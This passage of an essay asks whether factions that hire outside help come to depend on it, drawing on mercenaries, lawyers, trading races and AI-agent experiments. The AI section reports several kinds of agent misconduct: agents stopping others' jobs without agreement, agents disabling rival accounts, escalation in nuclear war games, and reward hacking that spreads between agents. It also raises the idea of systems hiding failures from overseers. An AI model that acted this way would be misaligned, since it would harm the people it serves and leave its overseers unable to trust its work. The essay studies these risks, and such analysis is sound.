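Stefan Dušan, the king of Serbia, supported Kantakouzenos in 1342 and went over to the regency the following year. For a time he was close to being a kingmaker, and he took land in return for his support. In 1342 the city of Serres, which was loyal to the regency, refused to surrender to Kantakouzenos and his Serbian allies. Dušan captured it for himself in 1345, when he was supposed to be the regency's ally. By the end of the war he held Macedonia and Albania, and he soon added Epirus and Thessaly. Bulgaria, another ally of the regency, gained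 northern Thrace.

Kantakouzenos replaced his Serbian allies with Turkish ones. He could choose between several small Turkish states, called emirates, across the Aegean in Anatolia. His first important Turkish ally was Umur, emir of Aydin. In 1344 crusaders from western Europe seized Umur's port of Smyrna. According to the Foundation of the Hellenic World, a Greek cultural institution, Kantakouzenos then turned to Orhan, ruler of the Ottoman emirate. He married his daughter to Orhan, and Ottoman troops secured his victory in 1346 and 1347.

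The regency hired Turks too. In 1343 it had the use of 22 Turkish ships, according to NovoScriptorium's *Turkic immigrants in the Eastern Roman State* (2019), and it tried and failed to bribe one of Kantakouzenos's Turkish allies. Soldiers from the emirate of Saruhan fought for Kantakouzenos and later for the empress. This resembles the case where factions can switch between interchangeable suppliers, and no single emir could demand much by threatening to leave.

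The low price was misleading because the Turks took much of their reward by plunder. Umur's men pillaged Thrace as they advanced, and the troops from Saruhan devastated both Bulgarian and Byzantine land while in the empress's pay. The villagers who suffered these losses had no part in the bargain. The raids also left the empire with fewer people to tax and recruit, so whoever won would be less able to manage without outside troops.

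The choice of suppliers also narrowed during the 1340s, when the Ottomans conquered Karasi, a neighboring emirate that had sent Kantakouzenos soldiers, and probably took over its fleet. When civil war returned in 1352, John V had several thousand Serbian cavalry, and about 10,000 Ottoman cavalry fought for Kantakouzenos and his son. Outsiders were now doing most of the fighting over the Byzantine throne. The Serbian and Ottoman forces met near Didymoteicho in October, and the Ottomans won.

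That same year the Ottomans seized a fortress near Gallipoli, on the European side of the Dardanelles. The Foundation of the Hellenic World says that an earthquake in March 1354 drove the Byzantine inhabitants out of the area, which let Orhan's son Suleiman establish a permanent Ottoman settlement there. Kantakouzenos, who had invited the Ottomans into his wars, lost popularity and then his throne before the end of the year. According to *The Balkans*, an article about a Venetian ambassador's report of August 1354, people in Constantinople were discussing whether to hand the empire to Venice, Serbia or Hungary. They wanted to be rid of the Ottomans but saw no way to manage without another outside power.

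The Byzantine war fits the argument from rivalry better than the Carnatic Wars do. The Serbs and Turks did not coordinate, and they fought each other in 1344 and 1352, though neither eliminated the other during these years. Both still gained at the empire's expense while the Byzantine factions competed for their help. John V kept his throne but ruled a much smaller state.

It is less certain how much of this the civil war caused. By 1337 at the latest, the Ottomans had ships that could cross the straits, so they could have raided Thrace without an invitation. Dušan sent raiders into Macedonia as soon as Andronikos died, before either faction had offered him anything. The war probably made both conquests faster and easier, but a united empire might have lost some of the same land.

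### Why the Swiss did not rule their employers

The Swiss cantons supplied some of the best infantry in Europe during the Italian Wars (1494–1559), in which France, Spain, the Holy Roman Empire and the Italian states fought over Italy. Both sides often hired Swiss soldiers, who could do their employers great harm by leaving.

At Novara in 1500, Louis XII of France had about 10,000 Swiss in his army, and Ludovico Sforza, the duke of Milan, had many as well. The cantons' contracts stated that their men would not have to fight other Swiss. The duke's Swiss refused to fight and arranged to go home. Sforza tried to slip out among them in disguise, but the French caught him, and he lost his duchy for good. In this case the outsiders did coordinate, through an open agreement that protected their own lives, and this harmed the employer who had fewer alternatives.

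Swiss soldiers could also push a commander into a bad decision. In 1522, at Bicocca near Milan, unpaid Swiss in the French army threatened to leave unless their general attacked at once. He gave way, and they charged a strongly defended position. More than 3,000 of his men died, and the French soon withdrew from Lombardy. Their leverage let the Swiss choose the day of the battle, but they did not use it to govern France.

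The Swiss did briefly dominate Milan after the French lost the city in 1512. They helped install Ludovico's son Maximilian as duke and defended him against a French army in 1513. But after the French returned in 1515, several cantons accepted a French peace offer and took their men home. The rest lost the battle of Marignano to an army with 72 guns and thousands of German infantry. The cantons then made a lasting peace with France, kept some of Milan's territory south of the Alps, and went back to supplying soldiers.

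The Swiss therefore gained power only over a weak employer, and only for a few years. Several differences help explain why they did not end up like the Company or the Ottomans.

| | British in the Carnatic | Ottomans in Byzantium | Swiss in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main payment | Cash, land and rights to revenue | Plunder, followed by land | Wages and pensions |
| Length of service | Permanent garrisons | Repeated campaigns, then settlement | Usually one campaign at a time |
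| Possible replacements | Few after the French defeat | Fewer after the conquest of Karasi | German infantry |
| Employer's own strength | A private army, often unpaid | Few troops and a shrinking territory | In France, large revenues, cavalry and artillery |

The form of payment probably mattered a lot. A king who paid wages still had his tax system when the soldiers left, even if his treasury was empty. The nawab handed over the districts that produced his revenue, so each payment made the next one harder. For governments using AI, a subscription they can cancel would be like paying wages, and giving an AI lasting control over a budget or a weapons system would be like handing over districts.

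Competition from the Germans also limited the leverage of Swiss mercenaries. At Pavia in 1525, the French king's army included about 8,000 Swiss and 9,000 German and Italian mercenaries, while his opponents had 12,000 Germans. Employers could replace Swiss infantry, and the spread of firearms was already making massed pikemen less valuable. The bargaining models predict that factions are protected in this way when they can switch suppliers. But the Byzantines could also switch between Turkish emirates and still lost their land, so competition cannot be the whole explanation.

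The cantons' aims and organization may be just as important. They were a loose league that often disagreed about which foreign power to support, and they had no shared government capable of running a conquered state. Most of the soldiers wanted pay and a safe return. An AI system that wanted only a modest reward might be similarly harmless to a strong employer, but the case of the Swiss in Milan shows that such restraint can depend on circumstances.

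### The limits of historical analogy

These cases cannot be used to estimate how often outsiders take over from the factions that enlist them. The first two are well known because the outsiders gained so much, and the Swiss are included because they did not. A fair estimate would need a list of wars in which both sides had foreign help, chosen regardless of outcome, including the many in which both sets of foreigners went home. Even within these three cases, the effect of rival outsiders is hard to separate from the effects of weak states, bad luck or an earthquake.

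The order of events in the Carnatic is another difficulty. Muhammad Ali had real bargaining power between 1749 and 1754, when British and French forces were both strong. He lost control of his troops, revenue and diplomacy mostly after 1763, when the British had little competition. His case therefore supports the contest model's implication that factions can come to rely on outsiders while several compete, and suffer for it once only one remains. It is much weaker evidence that outsiders gain power as a group while they are still rivals.

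Some of the evidence also comes from people with reputations to defend. Kantakouzenos wrote a history of his own civil war, and much of what historians know of Muhammad Ali's early career comes from his court's official chronicle. British complaints about the nawab's debts often came from people on one side of a political fight in London.

The biggest difference from AI is that all these outsiders had homelands and armies of their own. The Company could bring in ships, officers and money from Britain, the Ottomans could retreat across the straits, and the Swiss could go home. *The French in India under Dupleix* points out that naval strength elsewhere also affected the contest in India, because England's larger navy left France's overseas possessions with insecure supply lines. An AI system runs on hardware that people own and supply with electricity, usually inside some government's territory.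 A government that controls the data centers can switch off the systems running in them, but the nawab had no similar control over the Company's soldiers.

In other ways AI could be harder to contain than foreign soldiers. One AI model can work for any number of factions at once, while an emir could send the same 10,000 horsemen to only one side at a time. Foreign soldiers also needed food, pay and rest, which limited how much of a ruler's business they could take over. AI companies are closer to the East India Company, since they have owners, employees and a home government, but they do not command an army as it did.

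## Measured human contests in which both sides hire help

Arbitrators and stock exchanges record ordinary contests as well as memorable ones, so researchers can compare what happens when neither side, one side or both sides have help. Some of the best records come from New Jersey, where police officers and firefighters went to arbitration when they could not agree with their town on pay. In *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013) collected 814 of these disputes from 1978 to 1995 to find out what each side gained by hiring a lawyer.

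### Lawyers in wage disputes

New Jersey used final-offer arbitration, in which the union and the employer each propose a pay raise and the arbitrator must choose one of the two offers. Ashenfelter and colleagues assume that the arbitrator first decides what raise would be fair and then picks the closer offer. If the union asks for 6 percent and the employer offers 2 percent, the union wins whenever the arbitrator thinks a fair raise is above 4 percent. A lawyer can help by changing the arbitrator's opinion of what is fair.

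Suppose a lawyer moves that opinion by 2 percent of the town's wage bill and costs 0.5 percent. If only the union hires one, the union gains 1.5 percent after the fee and the town loses 2 percent. If both hire lawyers, the effects cancel and each side has only paid the 0.5 percent fee. Each side does better by hiring a lawyer whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here whenever a lawyer working for only one side improves that side's result by more than the fee.

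To see whether real disputes fit this pattern, Ashenfelter and colleagues compared results with and without lawyers in New Jersey and in three sets of cases that other researchers had collected. The table gives the results in percent.

| Dispute and result | Neither side has a lawyer | Only the party named has one | Only its opponent has one | Both have one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey pay disputes: employer wins | 41 | 71 | 19 | 45 |
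| Disputed firings: union wins | 57 | 75 | 46 | 65 |
| Pittsburgh lawsuits: share of claim awarded to plaintiff | 60 | 82 | 24 | 65 |
| California custody disputes: mother gets custody | 75 | 86 | 49 | 65 |

In New Jersey, an employer had a 45 percent chance of winning when both sides had lawyers, and nearly the same chance when neither did. If only the employer had given up its lawyer, its chance would have fallen to 19 percent. If only the union had done so, the employer's chance would have risen to 71 percent. Each side therefore stood to lose 26 percentage points by giving up its lawyer alone. This loss is a direct estimate of dependence as the argument from rivalry defines it, before subtracting the lawyer's fee.

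After allowing for how reasonable the two offers were, Ashenfelter and colleagues estimate that a lawyer raised either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. This was equivalent to moving the arbitrator's idea of a fair raise by 2.1 points in a union's favor or 2.5 in an employer's. A permanent raise of 1 percent was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 to a police officer over time, while a case cost the union about $5,000 in legal fees and the employer up to $15,000. By their estimate, a lawyer was well worth hiring even for a group of 5 to 10 employees.

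The Pittsburgh lawsuits fit the pattern less closely, because the defendant has a strong reason to hire a lawyer first but the plaintiff has none. If the plaintiff's lawyer takes the usual third of the award, a plaintiff facing a defendant without a lawyer keeps about 55 percent of the claim with a lawyer and 60 percent without. A defendant who hires a lawyer, however, cuts the award to an unrepresented plaintiff from 60 percent of the claim to 24. The plaintiff then does better by hiring a lawyer too, keeping 43 percent instead of 24, so one side's incentive to hire first can be enough to make both sides hire.

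None of these comparisons comes from an experiment. Lawyers may turn down weak cases, which would make them look more effective than they are. In the custody disputes, fathers who hire lawyers may be the ones who want custody, which could also explain why mothers did worse when both parents had lawyers than when neither did. Ashenfelter and colleagues point out that lawyers were also found to help in several studies where researchers offered them at random to people, including tenants and juvenile defendants.

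The finding that lawyers on opposite sides cancel out each other's effect is less certain than the finding that a lawyer helps when only one side has one. Only 61 of the New Jersey cases had no lawyer on either side, so the comparison could miss a difference of 10 percentage points.

### How hiring spread

In 1978, both sides had lawyers in 30 percent of New Jersey's cases. The share averaged 44 percent from 1978 to 1983, 51 percent from 1984 to 1989, and 67 percent from 1990 to 1995. By the end of that period, unions and employers were each hiring lawyers about 90 percent of the time.

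Unions started using lawyers earlier than employers did. Over the whole period, unions used them in 83 percent of cases and employers in 62 percent, which helps explain why employers won only 39 percent of the time. In years when employers narrowed this gap by 10 percentage points, their win rate was about 5 points higher. The average result may be the same when both sides use lawyers as when neither does, but a side that is slow to hire them loses more often until it catches up.

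Employers used lawyers in 57 percent of their first arbitrations, 62 percent of the next three and 68 percent after that. Their use rose even though towns and unions often faced each other again, which in theory should have let a town go without a lawyer in the hope that the union would do the same next time. Ashenfelter and colleagues suggest that employers gradually learned how dangerous it was to go without lawyers, or that they went without at first and unions did not follow. Cases also took months and sometimes more than a year, so a side that hired a lawyer early could benefit for some time before the other responded. If the other side could have responded at once, neither would have gained by hiring first.

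Some unions and employers manage to limit legal help. Their contracts send certain grievances to "expedited arbitration", which usually bans lawyers and sets no precedent. This ban is probably easier to keep than one on military AI, because each side can see whether the other has brought a lawyer to the hearing and a contract binds them both. The lower stakes presumably help too.

Lawyers may also have helped in the early years by making offers more realistic. People often end up in arbitration because each side is too optimistic about what the arbitrator will decide, and a lawyer can tell a client that an offer is unrealistic. In the first six years, the gap between the two sides' offers was usually 2 to 3 percentage points, and it was more than half a point narrower when the employer had a lawyer. That effect disappeared after 1983, and union lawyers never had a measurable one. The overall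 gap had fallen to about 1.5 points by 1984, perhaps partly because both sides had learned what arbitrators would accept. An AI adviser could help a faction in the same way by telling it that it was likely to lose. But in New Jersey, both sides kept paying for lawyers long after this benefit had disappeared.

### Races between high-speed traders

In financial markets, the help that rivals buy is mostly speed. When the price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago, shares in funds that track the same index of large American companies are still on sale elsewhere at the old price for a moment. The first trader to buy them makes an almost certain profit. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

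*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied this particular trade. As traders competed to be faster, the typical opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005, when the data begin, to 7 milliseconds by 2011, but its profitability stayed about the same (Romero, 2015, *The Need for (Trading) Speed*).

The prize remains because exchanges process orders one at a time. Even if every trader sees the news at the same instant and has identical equipment, one order will be processed first. Budish, Cramton and Shim propose replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, held, for example, every tenth of a second. Traders whose orders arrived in the same interval would have to compete on price, and being a microsecond faster would rarely matter.

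Ordinary market data leave out orders that fail, so researchers could not see who had lost a race or even that a race had happened. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, solved this by obtaining 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange from 43 trading days in 2015. The messages included the exchange's replies to traders who had arrived too late.

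A typical stock among the 100 largest had about one race a minute. The winner most often beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the average race was worth only about £2. But races accounted for about 22 percent of trading in these stocks. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. Other ways of identifying races give worldwide estimates between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion. All the worldwide figures are extrapolated from one exchange and are not adjusted for differences in how countries organize their markets.

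Six firms accounted for 82 percent of the wins in these races and 87 percent of the losses. They took about 80 percent of the trades available in races but had offered only 42 percent of them, so much of the money came from firms outside the top six. Traders who offer to buy and sell stocks protect themselves by setting slightly worse prices for everyone. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 percent. In New Jersey the two sides and their taxpayers or members paid for the lawyers, whereas in these markets people who aren't racing bear much of the cost.

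As with lawyers, the help brought benefits first. Until the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most financial transactions. As computers replaced them, trading became considerably cheaper, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. By 2015 a firm that went back to human traders would have lost every race, because no human can react in a few millionths of a second. Firms in these races depended completely on their machines, but the machines had no aims of their own, and their owners kept the profits.

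### Who earned the money

The traders spend part of the prize on microwave links, undersea cables, specialized hardware and the engineers who build these systems. They also pay the exchanges for the fastest data feeds and for the right to place their computers next to the exchanges' computers. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, estimate that American stock exchanges earned $675 million to $790 million from such services in 2015. Assuming growth of 10 percent a year, they put the figure for 2022 at $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion.

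The same exchanges earn very little from trading itself. Their average fee is about a hundredth of a cent per share for each side of a trade, because a trader can buy the same stock on any exchange and will avoid one that charges more. But only Nasdaq can sell a place beside Nasdaq's computers, and that place is useless for winning races on the New York Stock Exchange. This difference is good evidence for the bargaining models' prediction that rivalry between sellers removes their leverage only where customers can replace one seller with another.

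Traders still have some leverage over the price of speed. Suppose one fast trader refuses to pay every exchange except one, and offers better prices there than anyone offers elsewhere. Other traders' business will follow, and the remaining exchanges will lose out. To prevent this, exchanges must leave each fast trader enough profit to make the move unattractive. In the model by Budish and colleagues, *M* exchanges facing *N* fast traders can together collect less than this share of the prize:

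*M* / ((*M* − 1)(*N* − 1))

With three exchanges and six fast traders, the limit is 30 percent. The traders keep the rest, but they must pay for their cables, hardware and staff out of it.

A rough check suggests that the exchanges' real share is similar. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the 2018 prize on the three main American exchange groups was about $2.7 billion. If the exchanges' income from speed grew by 10 percent a year from 2015, it would have been $0.9 billion to $1.05 billion in 2018, or a little over a third of the prize. The true share could be much higher or lower, because estimates of the prize vary widely and some customers buy fast data for other purposes.

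The 2015 model assumes that traders compete until they have spent the entire prize on speed, so in the model the suppliers take in all the money and the traders make no net gain. In practice, some traders probably keep a profit because they have better technology or staff than newcomers can easily match. None of these studies measures how much profit traders keep after all their costs.

### Helpers with an interest in the contest

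Exchanges that profit from selling speed have a reason to keep the race going. In the model by Budish and colleagues, the first exchange to switch to frequent auctions would attract all the trading by giving investors better prices, and it could charge a fee. But rivals could soon copy it, and then trading fees would fall back to zero and no exchange would earn anything from speed. If exchanges expect to be copied quickly, each can do better by not switching, even without an explicit agreement.

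The exchanges show more clearly than lawyers do how helpers can benefit as a group while being rivals. They compete for customers, but they share an interest in a design that makes customers pay for speed. Budish and colleagues think regulators could end the stalemate with a modest incentive, such as a short period in which no other exchange could copy the first one to switch.

Lawyers may have a similar interest in the rules of trials. Ashenfelter and colleagues cite Tullock, the contest theorist, who argued in 1980 that trials run by opposing lawyers lead to more legal spending than the European system, in which the judge leads the inquiry. Tullock, himself a lawyer, thought the profession opposed the European system because it would put many lawyers out of work. Ashenfelter and colleagues ask whether some rules of procedure increase demand for lawyers but do not test this.

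Lawyers and exchanges may have an interest in keeping the rules without having the political power to keep them. Showing that power would require evidence that they had blocked reforms that would otherwise have passed, which these studies do not look for. In the clearest official statement the studies cite, a 2014 speech, Mary Jo White, then head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, was wary of dictating a trading speed but open to frequent auctions if exchanges chose to adopt them. This left the decision to the exchanges, which would lose money if they all made the change, according to the later model.

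## Experiments with AI agents that serve opposing people

New Jersey's towns and unions had almost two decades to learn what happens when both sides hire lawyers. AI agents that act for people with competing interests are much newer, and most of the evidence about them comes from simulations. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closest to testing whether people do worse as a group when each has their own AI helper.

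### One agent each or one for everyone

Paliskara and colleagues set up 77 scenarios in which several people wanted different things from one shared resource. In some runs, a single AI agent, the coordinator, served everyone. In others, each person had their own agent, and these agents either could or could not message each other. They tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, though not every model in every setting, and usually ran each scenario 20 times under each arrangement.

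In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an AI budget that was too small for all their overnight jobs. In another, four programmers each wanted a fix added to shared software before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, which could see them only by moving another patient's routine appointment. The table gives results for two Anthropic models, as percentages of the best possible outcome.

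| Setting | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent each, able to talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 30 |
| AI budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 |
| Software deadline | Claude Opus 5 | 92 | 81 |
| Software deadline | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 84 | 71 |
| Clinic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74 | 65 |

The fourth setting involved group food orders and travel bookings. When one person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, the coordinator honored it about twice as often as separate agents did.

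Much of the loss came from poor organization. In the budget setting, 66 percent of Sonnet 5 agents took any action in teams of four, but only 10 percent in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, the agent placing the order had almost always received the request but often completed the order before reading it. When the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent of previously failed Opus 5 runs honored the request, compared with 46 percent when they reran the same cases without the block.

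Some agents also acted aggressively. In the budget setting, OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually completed more valuable work than other runs of the same scenario, so the aggression did not cause the group's losses.

Unlike the cost of opposing lawyers in the wage disputes, some of these losses disappeared with better instructions. When the researchers told the clinic's agents to insist on same-day appointments, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 71 to 95 percent, higher than the coordinator's 84 percent.

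Another remedy was to add a lead agent to direct the others, which improved results at every team size in the budget setting. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. This complicates the argument from rivalry, because such gains can lead people who start with separate AI systems to put one system in charge of them all, and that system would have more leverage than any of the separate ones. Hostile factions would probably refuse to share a leader, though. A lead also isn't always necessary, because Opus 5 agents in the software setting did about as well without one when they knew the release manager's order of priorities.

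*Worse Together* measures neither leverage nor dependence. It doesn't compare AI users with people working without AI, so it can't show whether AI left its users worse off. The users also weren't enemies, and the scenarios left room for useful compromises.

### Does a stronger agent win better terms?

If a stronger agent wins better terms, one side's upgrade gives the other a reason to upgrade too. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) tested whether stronger agents win better terms. Nine language models bargained over 50 products across electronics, vehicles and real estate, at five buyer budgets. Each model played buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which another AI model had estimated.

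The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 on both sides as a baseline. Sellers who used a weaker model received 7 to 14 percent less for the same products, while buyers who used one paid only 1 to 2 percent more. Sellers therefore had a much stronger reason to upgrade. Weaker agents also disobeyed their users more often. The weakest Qwen model in this comparison exceeded its budget in about 12 percent of cases, while DeepSeek-R1 did so in less than 2 percent. The price differences come from only 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, and some of the weaker models were much older than DeepSeek-R1.

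Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents that traded real people's possessions. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got $100 to spend. Their agents then negotiated in four parallel markets without further human involvement. In two markets, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees carried out the deals from one all-Opus market, where agents had agreed on 186 sales worth just over $4,000.

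For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so each advantage was worth roughly 12 or 13 percent. Assuming the two effects are additive, upgrading both sides from Haiku to Opus would raise the price by only 23 cents, so the advantages would nearly cancel, as in the wage disputes. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, so Opus may have found some trades that Haiku missed.

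People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. A faction that doesn't notice its agent is getting worse deals has no reason to upgrade. But a company making thousands of purchases could compare its prices with other buyers' and might notice sooner than Anthropic's volunteers would.

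A stronger agent's advantage is less predictable when the two sides use models from different developers. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew how much demand to expect bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. When a GPT-5.2 seller faced the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35.2 percent of the joint profit. Upgrading the buyer to GPT-5.2 raised its share only to 37.9 percent. But when Alibaba's best model sold to other developers' models, it kept only 27 percent.

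In Liang and Xu's experiment, instructions mattered more than the choice of model. They told each agent how costly delay would be, and these settings accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in how agents divided the profit. They also cite an MIT competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), in which 286 people wrote instructions for agents that held more than 180,000 negotiations. The wording of the instructions was a central influence on the results. In *Project Deal*, by contrast, telling Claude to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. A faction may therefore gain more from better instructions than from a stronger model, but neither is certain to help.

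Unlike rivals in the Tullock contest, Liang and Xu's negotiators gained when both sides used stronger models. Pairs of the strongest models captured 98.9 percent of the possible joint profit, before the cost of delay, compared with 91 percent for the weakest group. In 19 percent of negotiations, the weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side, which the strongest never did. These gains give both sides a reason to use AI even without rivalry and make it less attractive for them to return to human negotiators together. An experiment on trade can therefore overstate how much rivalry drives AI's spread.

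Tests with one buyer and one seller can also mislead. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament in which several kinds of software agent competed for scarce demand. An agent trained only on isolated negotiations found far fewer partners once rivals entered the market. Training the same kind of agent against rivals prevented that drop, but the agent then failed because the data it received in use didn't match its training data. A faction that relies on one-on-one tests could easily buy the wrong AI system.

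### Simulated crises

War leaves less room for joint gains than trade. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. Each turn, both models simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each also sent a public signal, which didn't have to match its action. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

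At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its aggression only a quarter of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options on the list for making concessions or surrendering. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action.

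GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, usually showing restraint, but won six of its eight games with deadlines. It used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but rarely in the open-ended ones. Armies that test a model in calm conditions could therefore give it authority without knowing how it will behave in a crisis. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. The sample is also small, the models are no longer current, and Payne did not have people play the same games for comparison.

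Payne's games show how models act as leaders, but they do not test whether human leaders would let models decide, because the models made every decision for both countries. Payne notes that nobody proposes giving language models that power over nuclear weapons. The games also provide little evidence about speed, because each side had to wait for the other before starting a new turn. A model that escalates more slowly than a human would still have taken the same number of turns.

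For *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's moves in several strategy scenarios and then discuss what had happened. The trials suggested that AI strategists might trade dozens of moves a day, and that even models aware of the danger of escalation could be drawn into it. Mazarr worries that leaders would then be afraid to take back control, because the other country's AI would keep making moves while they deliberated. This extends Scharre's "arms race in speed" from the battlefield to national strategy.

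Mazarr calls the evidence "admittedly anecdotal", since it comes from only a few scenarios and models. No leaders took part, so the trials can't show whether people would fail to keep up or insist on a slower pace. Mazarr also thinks leaders may be too arrogant, and too unsure of the outcome, to ever hand over strategy completely. The trials make a loss of control easier to imagine but provide little evidence of how likely it is.

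Conflicts between AI agents can also escalate when nobody intended a contest. *When AI Agents Clash* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three Claude agents worked on the same software project with incompatible instructions. None of them knew the others were there. Each treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction, and they went on to disable rival accounts. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that institutions built for people assume human-speed oversight is enough, and that some institutions may come to consist only of agents where agents are faster or cheaper. A general who uses several AI systems could face the same kind of escalation within one army.

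### How separate systems come to behave alike

The agents in these experiments mostly work against each other, but separate AI systems could gain power as a group if they pushed people in the same direction. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how similar behavior can spread without a plan. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded.

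Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Their instructions were to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified and not to write code just to satisfy the tests. An honest agent therefore failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

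Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 percent cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 percent of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

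Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. No agent had to persuade another to join a plot. In a separate test, seeing the cheater's code was enough, so a message from the cheater recommending the method made no difference.

Hostile factions would not normally let their AI systems read each other's work, so this route matters less between enemies than within one side. But another of Vaid's results did not depend on contact between agents. Among agents working alone that read one extra sentence, saying the system would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, 44 percent cheated, compared with 6 percent of agents that had an empty team record and did not see the sentence. Two armies that reward their AI systems in similar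 ways could therefore get similar misconduct from both, even if the systems never communicated.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows that sharing the same information can have a similar effect. Groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs, but they often underused the available resources. When each agent also received a different number, which helped them avoid making the same choice, groups using a model called Sol completed 7.25 jobs on average instead of 6. Giving all nine the same number lowered the average to 5.12.

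Neither experiment shows that AI systems share a goal. Vaid's agents copied a way to pass a test, and nothing suggests they wanted more power or less supervision. If systems on opposing sides make the same mistake, both sides may suffer without any AI gaining power. The mistake would increase AI's power only if it made AI harder to remove, for example if both sides' systems hid their failures from the people who decide whether to keep using the systems.

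The similarity also has limits. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This supports Drexler's advice to use systems with different training, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model. Warnings also reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two warnings. But once the system had accepted a cheat, most agents cheated despite a warning.

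The cheating did not always last. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start.

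### An experiment that would test the argument

None of these experiments combines two opposing factions, rival AI systems and a free choice of how much authority to delegate. Without that choice, an experiment can show how AI agents behave after people delegate to them, but not whether rivalry makes people delegate more.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing the question of choice. In the study, 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three, and on each turn a player could act alone or use AI. Each player tried three kinds of help in separate games: an advisor that proposed moves, a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate that acted without asking for approval. Afterwards, 44 percent said they would prefer the advisor in future, 19 percent the delegate, 15 percent the coach and 21 percent none of them.

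The players preferred to keep control even though groups with access to the delegate earned the most, about 16 percent more than groups without AI. That gain was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several kinds of help. Offers that people wrote themselves were also better in groups with access to the delegate, so delegates seemed to help even people who weren't using them. In a war, by contrast, one side's better move hurts the other. All three players had the same AI, and nobody had told them it was better than people at the game, so they had little reason to fear falling behind.

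A better test would use a strategy game that people can learn to play well without AI. Pairs of two-person teams would play for money once a week for six weeks. The first session would be without AI, to train the players and measure their skill. In later sessions, each team would decide before every round which choices to make itself, which to make with AI advice, and which to leave to AI entirely. Researchers would assign the teams at random to five conditions:

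| Opponent | AI available |
|---|---|
| Another team | None |
| Another team | One system, which helps only the team that offers it more |
| Another team | One system, which helps both teams at a low fixed price |
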